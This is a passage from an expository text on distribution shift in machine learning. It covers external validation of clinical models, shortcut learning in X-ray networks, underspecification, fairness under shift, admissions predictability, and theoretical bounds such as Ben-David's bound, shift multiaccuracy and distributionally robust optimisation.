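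Researchers can also study only the systems they are allowed to see, and these may not be typical. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, which developers rarely release. Hospitals can compare Epic's scores with their own patients' outcomes, and the company says its customers have "complete transparency" into the model. But the Michigan researchers criticised how little outsiders could learn about it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation and that much of health AI falls outside conventional regulation.

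pymetrics provided its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union does for large online platforms. Their own agreement with pymetrics barred them from sharing the data and required them to delete it once their access ended on December 31, 2025, so other researchers cannot check the results without the company's permission.

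## Tests on data from new places, times and populations

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis alert before outside researchers reported that it did poorly at ranking patients by risk. A developer or buyer can look for such problems earlier by testing the finished model on past cases from elsewhere whose outcomes are known.

### How the tests work

Before training, developers usually set aside a random part of their data, often a fifth, and later test the learned rule on it. This held-out sample contains new people, so it shows whether the rule has merely memorised its training cases. But if all the data come from one hospital, the same machines measured the people in both sets and the same staff recorded what happened to them. Let R_P(*f*) be the average error of a rule *f* on cases from a distribution P. If P is the training distribution, the held-out sample estimates R_P(*f*),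 but another hospital that buys the rule needs R_Q(*f*), where Q is the distribution of its own patients. A larger held-out sample makes the estimate of R_P(*f*) more precise but does not show how far R_Q(*f*) differs from it.

External validation estimates R_Q(*f*) for one Q, such as the patients of another hospital. In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) trained rules on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg, Germany, and applied them unchanged to 301 children in Düsseldorf. Their best rule, made of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.96 for diagnosing appendicitis on held-out Regensburg patients and 0.85 in Düsseldorf. For predicting complications, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75.

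The two hospitals differed in most of the recorded facts. Ultrasound showed the appendix in 65% of the Regensburg children and 24% of the Düsseldorf children. Surgeons operated on 38% in Regensburg and 81% in Düsseldorf, so a rule trained to predict surgery had partly learned one hospital's surgical practice. The area under the precision-recall curve hardly changed for diagnosis (0.94 and 0.95), but this measure depends on how common the outcome is, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that performance held up. Random guessing would have scored 0.43 on the Regensburg data and 0.76 on the Düsseldorf data.

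Adding four-fifths of the Düsseldorf children to the training data raised the AUC for diagnosis only from 0.85 to 0.87. This is weak evidence against retraining, because only about 60 children were left for testing.

### How much accuracy falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms that read medical images and compared each algorithm's performance on internal and external data. Performance was lower on external data for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of them and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The studies used different performance measures, so not all of these are drops in AUC.

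If a change of site made no difference, about half of the scores would have fallen by chance, so a fall in 81% of them is good evidence of a real decline. Yu and colleagues warn that the external datasets were usually smaller, which makes the estimate of each drop imprecise, and that studies with poor results may not have been published. They found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a buyer could not have used the features they examined to predict which algorithms would maintain their performance at a new site.

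Average losses are often modest. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, another review, reports an average drop of 6% in 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, but the results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists several models that kept almost all their accuracy on external data, and one based on voice recordings whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

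The spread of results matters more than the average to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a rule. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) combines studies of rules that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease. The rules found 92% of patients with lupus in the 20 studies with only internal tests and 90% in the nine with external tests. The two figures are close, but the 95% prediction interval for the external tests, the range in which a further study's result would probably fall, runs from 32% to 99%.

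Simple rules have the same problem. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used logistic regression to predict deaths in intensive care, training a rule at each of ten US hospitals and testing it at the others. The median change in AUC was a loss of only 0.018, but a quarter of the transfers lost more than 0.065 and another quarter gained more than 0.032. Calibration was worse, with a median slope of 0.85 at new hospitals. The slope equals 1 when the predicted risks are right and falls below 1 when they are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. When they pooled the hospitals into four regions and tested rules from one region in another, the median slope was 0.97 and the AUC hardly changed, so training on data from several hospitals seems to help.

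### Models that recognise the hospital

A rule often fails at a new site because it relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, researchers trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested them on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The AUCs were:

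| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a held-out sample that mixed patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931, far above its score at either hospital alone. The score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai's above NIH's, would therefore do well. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without, this ranking is correct 73% of the time. In another 25% of draws, both images come from the same hospital, and a random guess is right half the time. Together these give an AUC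 of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

A neural network can use this shortcut because hospitals leave traces in their images, such as the style of the marker for the patient's left or right side. A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The researchers also varied the frequency of pneumonia. When it was equally common at both hospitals, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as on the mixed sample. When it was about ten times as common at one of them, the score rose on the mixed sample but not in Indiana.

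The network's score of 0.815 in Indiana was well below its 0.931 on the mixed test, but above the 0.733 and 0.805 it scored in separate tests at each hospital. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The apparent drop arose because the mixed test had overstated how well the network read lungs, not because it read them worse in Indiana. Researchers could have found this from the separate tests alone, without any outside data.

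Networks may still learn shortcuts after researchers remove the obvious cues. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers cropped chest X-rays to the lungs, but networks trained to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia still learned to recognise where the images came from. One possible cue was the X-ray machine, if a hospital used one machine only on its COVID-19 ward. Scanner differences can also reduce performance where nobody suspects a shortcut. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres, in which a change of scanner manufacturer or scanning protocol lowered the AUC by 0.05 on average.

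### Equally accurate models that disagree

Recognising the hospital made the network more accurate on the mixed data, so retraining it would probably have produced the same fault. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this fault from underspecification, where the developer gets one of many equally good rules more or less by accident, and that rule may or may not work elsewhere.

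To detect underspecification, researchers trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and compared the results on "stress tests", cases designed to reveal a particular weakness. In one experiment, they trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. On ordinary held-out text, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate.

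The stress test used sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two people, one of them identified by profession. The rest of the sentence made the right answer clear, but a model could also guess from stereotypes about the profession. D'Amour and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers followed the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. It was almost unrelated to a model's accuracy on ordinary text, so picking the most accurate model would not have avoided the stereotypes. They also found signs of underspecification in a model that diagnoses skin conditions. Its accuracy for one skin type varied between seeds more than chance would easily explain, though they call this result exploratory.

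Equally accurate decision rules can also disagree about individuals, as Miller and Blume found. Suppose two rules make yes-or-no predictions and each is wrong about 10% of people in held-out data. Their disagreement can range from 0% of people, if they are wrong about the same people, to 20%, if they are never wrong about the same person. At a new site, their error rates may be higher, and they could then disagree about more than 20% of people.

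This variation is much like noise between judges, and developers can measure it in the same way, by training ten copies of a model and comparing their predictions for the same people. But a hospital installs only one model, whereas a court keeps all of its judges, so the chance effects of that model's training affect the same kinds of patients every time. Developers can reduce the variation by averaging the predictions of several copies, though the equivalent would be expensive for courts. Averaging does not remove errors that all the copies share, such as a reliance on the hospital's markers.

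### When accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

Held-out accuracy is still informative when models differ widely in quality. When researchers plot models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points lie close to a straight line for many image datasets. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern, which is usually called accuracy-on-the-line. For example, if models with 80% and 90% accuracy on old data have 70% and 82% on new data, a model with 85% on old data should have about 76% on new data. All three models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

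Medical images can follow the same pattern. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from other places, including Spain and Vietnam. In all 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic they looked at, the models with higher AUCs in Boston tended to have higher AUCs elsewhere.

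The pattern is less useful for choosing between good models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test. Their scores on most stress tests varied much more, and the standard test poorly predicted which models would do best on them. A buyer comparing the leading products often has to choose between models with similarly close standard scores.

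The line can also slope downwards if a correlation reverses. In the laboratory example with coloured digits, a model that relies more on colour does better on the old images and worse on the new ones.

The line is sometimes an artefact. Mattioli and colleagues trained models to predict whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year and tested them on people from other states. They first used language models to convert each person's record into a list of numbers, and many of the models trained on those lists gave the same answer for everyone. If 60% of people in one state and 80% in another earn less than $50,000, every model that always predicts "less" scores 60% in the first state and 80% in the second. These models all fall on the same point of the plot. Together with a cluster of working models elsewhere, they can produce a strong correlation, even though models that ignore their input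 have learned nothing that could carry over to another state.

Many researchers have looked for training methods that lose less accuracy on new data, a history that Dimitriadis and colleagues recount. DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, showed that ordinary training, done carefully, could match or beat many of these methods. WILDS then extended the tests to shifts that occur in practice, in medical images, satellite photographs and text. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, several of them from WILDS. It states that no existing method has yet shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the outcomes also mostly failed on natural shifts.

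For tabular data, the type of model may matter more than the training method. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) searched each of 40 datasets for a region that was hard to predict, trained models on the rest of the data and tested them on that region. A model that adds up smooth curves, one for each variable or pair of variables, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. The link between the variables and the outcome was the same inside and outside the region, so the result does not apply to concept shift.

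### Language models in emergency triage

Large language models might be less sensitive to a change of hospital, because most of what they have learned comes from elsewhere. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested this on emergency triage, where staff sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency. In Korean data, they trained conventional rules on 689 patients at one hospital and tested them on 580 at another. In US data, they trained the rules on patients from 2014–2016 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019.

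At the second Korean hospital, GPT-4o chose the same triage level as a panel of experts for 52% of patients, compared with 45% for logistic regression and 35% for a model made of decision trees. It did best when the prompt included the 40 most similar patients from the first hospital and their triage levels. Lee and colleagues report 72% accuracy for this method, but they also report that it rated 21% of patients as too urgent and 18% as not urgent enough, which would leave 61% correct. In the US data, the method reached 68%, no better than a much smaller language model trained on the hospital's records.

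They conclude that LLMs are more robust than older methods, but their results show only that GPT-4o was more accurate on the new Korean patients. They give no scores for new patients at the first hospital, so we can't tell how much accuracy any method lost when it was moved. The two conventional rules also had little training data and could not read the patients' written complaints, which would have made them less accurate at any hospital.

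To test for bias, Lee and colleagues took 205 US patients and changed only the stated sex and race, with two sexes and six racial groups. After they dropped records with too much missing information, 2,280 versions remained. These are the average levels that GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, assigned, where 1 is the most urgent:

| Race stated in the file | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
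| White | 3.05 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Native Hawaiian | 2.55 | 2.38 | 0.17 |
| Asian | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.06 |
| American Indian | 2.75 | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Hispanic | 2.85 | 2.80 | 0.05 |
| Black | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.00 |
| All | 2.76 | 2.65 | 0.11 |

The overall difference between men and women is 0.11, but it is nearly three times as large among white patients and absent among Black patients. An auditor who compared only men with women would miss this variation. The largest gap, between white men and Native Hawaiian women, is two-thirds of a level. These preferences run against the usual disparities in healthcare. Lee and colleagues cannot explain them, but suspect that the training that makes models safer is the cause.

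Two of the seven models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant differences. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced its largest gap from 0.66 to 0.23, but similar instructions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the US patients from 57% to 51%. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The bias test used patients from only one data source, so it cannot show whether a model that treats groups equally at one hospital will do so at another.

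### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested this with their X-ray models. Without correction, the models missed disease more often in some groups than in others. For an enlarged heart, the miss rates of the youngest and oldest adults differed by about 20 percentage points. Several standard corrections, such as giving more weight to the group with the worst results, nearly closed such gaps on held-out Boston patients with little loss of AUC.

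The corrections did not reliably carry over outside Boston. In 5 of the 16 combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 the relation was only weakly positive. A hospital could therefore buy the most accurate model and reasonably expect it to remain among the most accurate, but it could not expect the fairest model to remain among the fairest.

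The reason is clear from how the gap changes. For the error rates of women and men,

gap at the new site = old gap + (change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate)

A correction during training reduces the old gap but does not change the terms in brackets. Yang and colleagues describe a model trained at Stanford to identify X-rays with no sign of disease. At Stanford, it wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points.

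When Singh and colleagues moved intensive-care rules between hospitals, the share of deaths that a rule failed to predict typically differed by about nine percentage points between racial groups, sometimes in favour of the minority and sometimes against it. Neither AUC nor calibration indicated where the gap would be large. Pooling hospitals by region almost eliminated the loss of AUC but still left a typical gap of four points.

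Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model using only the original hospital's data. Choosing the model whose internal representation of an X-ray contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This fits the explanation that models use demographic traits as shortcuts that hold only locally. More varied training data may also help. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added artificial images of underrepresented groups and conditions to the training data and reported fairer results under shift.

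### When one applicant's outcome depends on the others

In all of these tests, a patient's outcome does not depend on who else is in the data. If the old patients reappeared in a new test, a model would do as well on them as before. Admissions are different because places are limited. A school that accepted an applicant last year might reject the same application this year because stronger candidates applied.

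Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, studied the predictability of admissions using applications to 199 New York City high school programmes. Even if a school never changes its rules, the link between an applicant's record and the outcome changes whenever the pool of applicants does, which is concept shift. Ranking the new applicants solves part of the problem. If a school has 100 places and ranks everyone by grades, a model can score the new applicants and predict that the top 100 will get in.

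This fails when a school uses more than one ranking. Suppose it has two places, and gives the first to the applicant with the best English score and the second to the remaining applicant with the best maths score. Ann is strong in English, Ben is strong in maths, and both get in. If a new applicant with better English arrives, Ann loses her place and Ben keeps his. If the new applicant is instead better at maths, Ben loses his place and Ann keeps hers. No fixed score can produce both results, because it would have to rank Ben above Ann in the first case and below her in the second.

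Dong and colleagues define the "variability" of an admissions rule as the number of different accepted applicants whom one newcomer might displace. It is 1 for a single ranking and 2 in the example. It reaches 6 in New York programmes that reserve places for students at three levels of grades and for disadvantaged students within each level. A separate measure, "instability", is the number of existing decisions that one newcomer can change. This can be higher when a school wants applicants who complement each other. If a music programme wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists, admitting a new cellist might lead it to also admit a violinist it had rejected, and to reject two bassists it had accepted.

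One study trained models on 2021 applicants and tested them on pools in which it replaced more and more of those applicants with applicants from 2022. To rule out other causes, it held the programmes' published rules fixed and calculated every outcome from them. Accuracy barely fell for programmes with a single ranking and fell further for programmes with higher variability. It also fell for the 2021 applicants who remained in the pool, even though the models had trained on their records. In a simulated school with unlimited places, accuracy on those applicants stayed roughly constant.

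New York City already gives students a rough forecast of their chances at each programme. The city avoids this problem by running the programmes' actual rules on assumed pools of applicants. This is possible only because the rules are explicit, so a college that reads essays or an employer that relies on interviews could not do the same.

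## What can be proved about error outside the training distribution

External validation measures a rule's error at one new site, once the outcomes there are known. Hospitals and courts often want a guarantee earlier, for cases on which nobody has tested the rule. Mathematicians have proved several such guarantees, but each requires an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

### Two worlds with the same training data

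Suppose a developer trains a rule on adults, and a hospital uses it on a population in which 10% of patients are children. Now imagine two possible worlds in which the adults have the same records and outcomes, so the training data are identical. The children's records are also identical, but each child has the disease in exactly one of the two worlds.

The training data are identical in both worlds, so they lead to the same rule. Its answer about any child is right in one world and wrong in the other. If the rule is wrong about 30% of the children in the first world, it is wrong about 70% of them in the second. The two error rates add up to 100% of the children, who make up 10% of all patients, so the rule errs on at least 5% of all patients in at least one of the worlds. Neither more data on adults nor a better training method would lower this minimum.

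Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved a formal version of this argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). Their theorem holds even if the developer has unlimited records of the new cases without their outcomes. Assuming covariate shift, which means that the link between facts and outcomes stays the same, does not help by itself. The training data contain no children, so both worlds are consistent with that assumption.

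A decision rule can also fail on new cases that are very similar to the old ones. In one of the paper's examples, the old cases are at the odd positions along a line and are all negative, while the new cases are at the even positions between them and are all positive. No position occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds. Yet the best simple cut-off for the old cases is wrong about nearly every new one. Real records are often so detailed that few new cases match an old one exactly.

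Every guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds. This includes the guarantees of conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single guess.

The same problem affects reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues give a pair of examples, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Patients' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the old data, patients are ill if they score below 70 or above 90, and healthy in between. The developer must pick one cut-off and classify everyone below it as ill. A cut-off of 70 misclassifies 10% of the old patients and a cut-off of 100 misclassifies 20%, so ordinary training picks 70.

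If the new patients all score above 90 and the old link still holds, the cut-off of 70 from ordinary training misclassifies every one of them, while reweighting gives a cut-off of 100, which classifies them all correctly. If the link has reversed for scores above 90, the results are swapped. The new records look the same in both cases, so a developer who reweights must assume covariate shift without being able to check it from those records.

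### The Ben-David bound

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. As before, R_P(*f*) is the error rate of a rule *f* on the old population and R_Q(*f*) its error rate on the new one. Then

R_Q(*f*) ≤ R_P(*f*) + ½ *d*(P,Q) + *λ*

The divergence *d*(P,Q) measures how much the two populations differ relative to the class of rules the developer is choosing from, such as all single cut-offs or all neural networks of a certain design. Any two rules in the class give different answers on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares, so it runs from 0 to 2. If the pair of rules with the largest difference gives different answers on 10% of the old cases and 70% of the new ones, *d* is 1.2. Estimating it requires records from both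 populations but no outcomes. In practice, developers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones, where high accuracy indicates a large divergence.

The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any single rule in the class achieves. A *λ* of 0.04 could mean that some rule errs on 1% of the old cases and 3% of the new ones. Training on the old data may not find that rule.

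The proof compares *f* with the best joint rule, *f*\*. On a new case, *f* can be wrong only if *f*\* is wrong or the two rules disagree. On the old cases, they disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates there. Their rate of disagreement on the new cases can be higher by at most half of *d*. Adding *f*\*'s error rate on the new cases gives the bound.

With an old error rate of 0.05, a divergence of 1.2 and a *λ* of 0.04, the bound is

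0.05 + 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.69

The rule is guaranteed to get no more than 69% of the new cases wrong, but tossing a coin would get only 50% wrong on average. The rule's actual error rate may be far lower, but we can't tell that from the bound. The bound can be even less informative for hospital X-rays. Zech and colleagues' networks could tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, which would put *d* close to 2 and the bound above 100%. Yet a pneumonia network trained at either hospital did much better than chance at the other.

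A developer also cannot estimate *λ* without outcomes for the new cases, and can only assume that it is small. The impossibility theorems show that no better proof could remove this difficulty, because neither a small divergence nor a small *λ* is enough on its own, even if covariate shift is also assumed.

### What happens when researchers calculate the bounds

Researchers have mostly used such bounds to inspire new training methods. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) asked whether the bounds work as guarantees. They reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had calculated the whole bound. Most of the bounds contained a term that requires outcomes from the new distribution, and many used a divergence that nobody can compute for a neural network.

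They then calculated four bounds for two tasks, recognising digits and reading chest X-rays. They mixed the datasets so that two favourable assumptions held, covariate shift and overlap. Overlap means that every kind of new case also occurs among the old ones. Together these assumptions rule out the two-worlds problem, because the old data then contain evidence about every kind of new case. Even so, all four bounds at first came out above 100%.

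Much of the looseness in the bounds came from the allowance for limited data, which grows as training moves a network further from its starting point. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced this allowance by using part of the training data to choose a better starting point and calculating the bounds on the rest. Some of the bounds then became informative. The tightest bound that needed no new outcomes used reweighting, which multiplies the allowance by the largest weight given to any case. That weight was about 11 in both tasks, so the allowance was as large as if they had about one-eleventh of the data.

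This result shows that a useful guarantee is possible for a neural network, but under conditions few hospitals could match. Breitholtz and Johansson treated the weights as known exactly, while a hospital would have to estimate them. Their guarantee applies to the average of many slightly altered copies of the network, not to the particular network a hospital would install. They also point out that no statistical test can confirm covariate shift.

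### Bounds that measure concept shift

Later researchers replaced *λ*, which had been assumed to be small, with an explicit measure of concept shift. The usual measure compares identical cases, so it is undefined where the old data contain no matching ones. Chen and Xia proposed comparing similar cases instead in 2025 and developed the method further in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026).

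Their method pairs old cases with new ones so that the total distance between the paired records is as small as possible. This is called optimal transport, because it resembles finding the cheapest way to move goods from warehouses to shops. A small added penalty spreads each case over several partners and ensures that there is only one best pairing. Covariate shift, *S*_cov, is then the cost of this pairing, and concept shift, *S*_con, is the average difference between the outcome distributions of the paired cases. The bound is

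R_Q(*f*) ≤ R_P(*f*) + *a* · *S*_cov + *b* · *S*_con

The constant *a* limits how fast the rule's error can change as the facts change, and *b* limits how fast it can change as the outcome changes. A rule whose predictions differ sharply between similar patients has a large *a*, which makes the bound loose.

In an invented example, the original patients each have a 10% risk of an illness, and a rule predicts 10% for each of them. Error is the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so the average error is 0.18. Each new patient is five years older than the original patient they are paired with and has a 14% risk. The prediction can change by at most one percentage point per year of age. Ignoring the small penalty, the bound on the new patients' average error is 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.27, which is much more informative than 0.69.

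Nobody observes a patient's risk, only whether the patient falls ill, so Chen and Xia estimate concept shift from the outcomes of the paired patients. In the example, the risks of two paired patients differ by only four percentage points, but their outcomes will differ about 21% of the time. The estimated bound would therefore be about 0.44. This is still a valid upper limit, but most of the estimated concept shift comes from chance. Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears when the facts fully determine the outcome, and they expect it to be small in problems that a model can learn well. Bail and sepsis are different because people with the same record often have different outcomes.

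Covariate shift is also hard to estimate when each record contains many facts. Two random samples from the same population will appear some distance apart, and with 20 facts per record, halving this spurious distance can take about a million (2²⁰) times as much data. Chen and Xia reduce this error by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between the halves and subtracting it from the distance between the populations.

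The paper tested the bound on data from a contest to predict the temperature at which altered enzymes change form. Its 2026 version trained a small neural network on 60 families of enzymes and calculated the bound for each of 120 others. The bounds followed the actual errors closely and indicated that concept shift was the main reason thousands of contestants had struggled to predict results for new families. On pictures of objects in different artistic styles, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the error during training.

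However, the method needs outcomes from both the old and the new population, and a hospital that has them can measure the new error directly. With 300 new cases and an error rate of 10%, counting the errors would usually give an estimate within about 3.4 percentage points of the true rate. The bound is therefore more useful for diagnosing why a rule fails than for predicting whether it will. More varied training cases may help if the failure comes mainly from covariate shift, but if it comes mainly from concept shift, the developer probably needs new outcomes to retrain the rule.

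### Shift multiaccuracy

In November 2026, Stavropoulos, in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), improved the classical bound without requiring new outcomes. The improvement comes from judging a rule *f* by how it compares with every rule *g* in a chosen class. Its shift multiaccuracy error is

SMAE(*f*) = max over *g* of [Pr_new(*f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*)) − Pr_old(*g*(*X*) ≠ *Y*)]

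The first probability is how often *f* and *g* disagree on the new cases, and the second is how often *g* was wrong on the old ones. If SMAE is close to zero, *f* disagrees with each rule in the class at most about as often as that rule was wrong on the old cases. For example, if a rule erred on 10% of the old cases, *f* disagrees with it on at most about 10% of the new ones. A developer can calculate everything in the definition from old cases with known outcomes and new cases without them.

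This leads to a short bound:

R_Q(*f*) ≤ SMAE(*f*) + *λ*

To see why, take the best joint rule *f*\* again. On new cases, *f* is wrong only if *f*\* is wrong or the two disagree. By definition, their disagreement rate on these cases is at most the error rate of *f*\* on the old cases plus SMAE. The error rates of *f*\* on the old and new cases add up to *λ*.

A developer can train *f* on the old data to make SMAE small, except for a remainder that depends on the divergence between the old and new records. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves on the old cases. The classical approach guarantees an error of at most opt + *λ* + divergence, and the new one lowers this to *λ* + divergence. The gain is therefore largest when even the best rule errs often. With no shift, *λ* is twice opt, so if the best rule errs on 20% of cases, the guarantee improves from 60% to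 40%. In the earlier example, removing the 0.05 and leaving the other terms unchanged would still give 0.64.

The idea draws on fairness research, where multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average in each of many groups, including overlapping ones such as women and older patients. Complexity theorists defined multiaccuracy in 2009, and in 2018 fairness researchers showed how to train predictors that satisfy it. Here each rule *g* defines groups by dividing the cases into those it flags and those it doesn't.

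One drawback is that *f* may have to choose some answers at random. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain record are ill. A rule that calls a random 30% of them ill disagrees with "everyone is healthy" 30% of the time and with "everyone is ill" 70% of the time, which matches those two rules' error rates. But it misdiagnoses 42% of the patients, whereas calling everyone healthy misdiagnoses 30%. A rule with a better guarantee can therefore do worse on familiar cases, and it makes the decisions noisy again. Stavropoulos notes that a developer can usually turn such a rule into a fixed one if no single record is too common.

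The method can also return no rule if it cannot certify that the old and new records are similar enough. This avoids false assurance, but the work is so far purely theoretical, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of facts and the precision required. The guarantee also contains *λ*, so a developer with no new outcomes cannot calculate its value.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

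Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set of possible new populations and chooses the rule whose worst result across that set is best:

choose *f* to minimise the largest R_Q(*f*) over all Q within distance *r* of P

If the new population lies within distance *r* of the old one, the rule's error will be no higher than the worst case the developer calculated, apart from sampling error.

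Suppose 10% of old cases are of a rare type. One rule errs on 5% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, and another errs on 10% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. Their error rates on the old mix are 8.5% and 11%, so ordinary training selects the first. If the share of rare cases could rise to 50%, their worst-case error rates are 22.5% and 15%, so distributionally robust optimization (DRO) selects the second. It does so whenever the allowed share of rare cases exceeds 20%. The choice of rule therefore depends on how large a shift the developer decides to allow for, which the old data can't settle because they show only the 10% share.

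Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound how far a DRO rule's error exceeds the best achievable in the new population. Two terms in the bound depend on *r*. One is proportional to the distance between the new population and the nearest population in the set, so it falls as *r* grows. The other is the error added by caution, which rises with *r*. The best *r* therefore depends on the size of the real shift, and they conclude that there is no principled way to set it without some information about that shift.

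In much of the earlier theory, *r* is chosen to cover sampling error, the difference between a sample and the population it came from. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that this difference shrinks as data accumulate, though very slowly when each record contains many variables. An *r* chosen this way offers little protection against a new population, which may remain just as different from the old one however much old data the developer collects.

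Other researchers use past errors to guide the choice of *r*. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets *r* near a high percentile of past forecast errors, which works if future forecasts miss by similar amounts. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) checks how often the actual cost stays within the stated worst-case cost in batches of test data. In its purchasing example, each unit bought costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 20. At the largest possible *r*, the buyer must allow for any level of demand, so the only safe decision is to buy the maximum, just as a court that guarded against every possible missed hearing would detain everyone.

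In robust satisficing, the developer sets an acceptable level of error instead of choosing *r*, and the method looks for the rule whose error rises most slowly beyond that level as the population moves away from the old one. Both robust satisficing and DRO need some knowledge of the shift. Li and colleagues find that DRO has the advantage when the size of the shift is known but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known but people badly underestimate the size.

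Results on real data are modest. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular datasets. An ordinary neural network scored 72.1 on average and 44.7 in the worst case. The best of three standard distributionally robust optimization methods raised the worst-case score to 47.8 but lowered the average to 70.0, and another lowered both. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 72.9 on average and 46.0 in the worst case without robust training. A guarantee about the worst case within a chosen set of distributions therefore does not ensure much better results for the people a rule serves worst.

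### Comparing the assumptions

| Approach | Assumption linking old and new cases | Data needed from the new population |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, as tested by Breitholtz and Johansson | Covariate shift holds, and every kind of new case occurs in the old data | Records |
| Ben-David bound | Some rule in the class does well on both populations (small *λ*) | Records |
| Chen and Xia's bound | Error changes gradually with facts and outcomes, at a known maximum rate | Records and outcomes |
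| Shift multiaccuracy | Some rule in the class does well on both populations (small *λ*) | Records |
| DRO | The new population lies within distance *r* of the old one | None, but some evidence must justify *r* |

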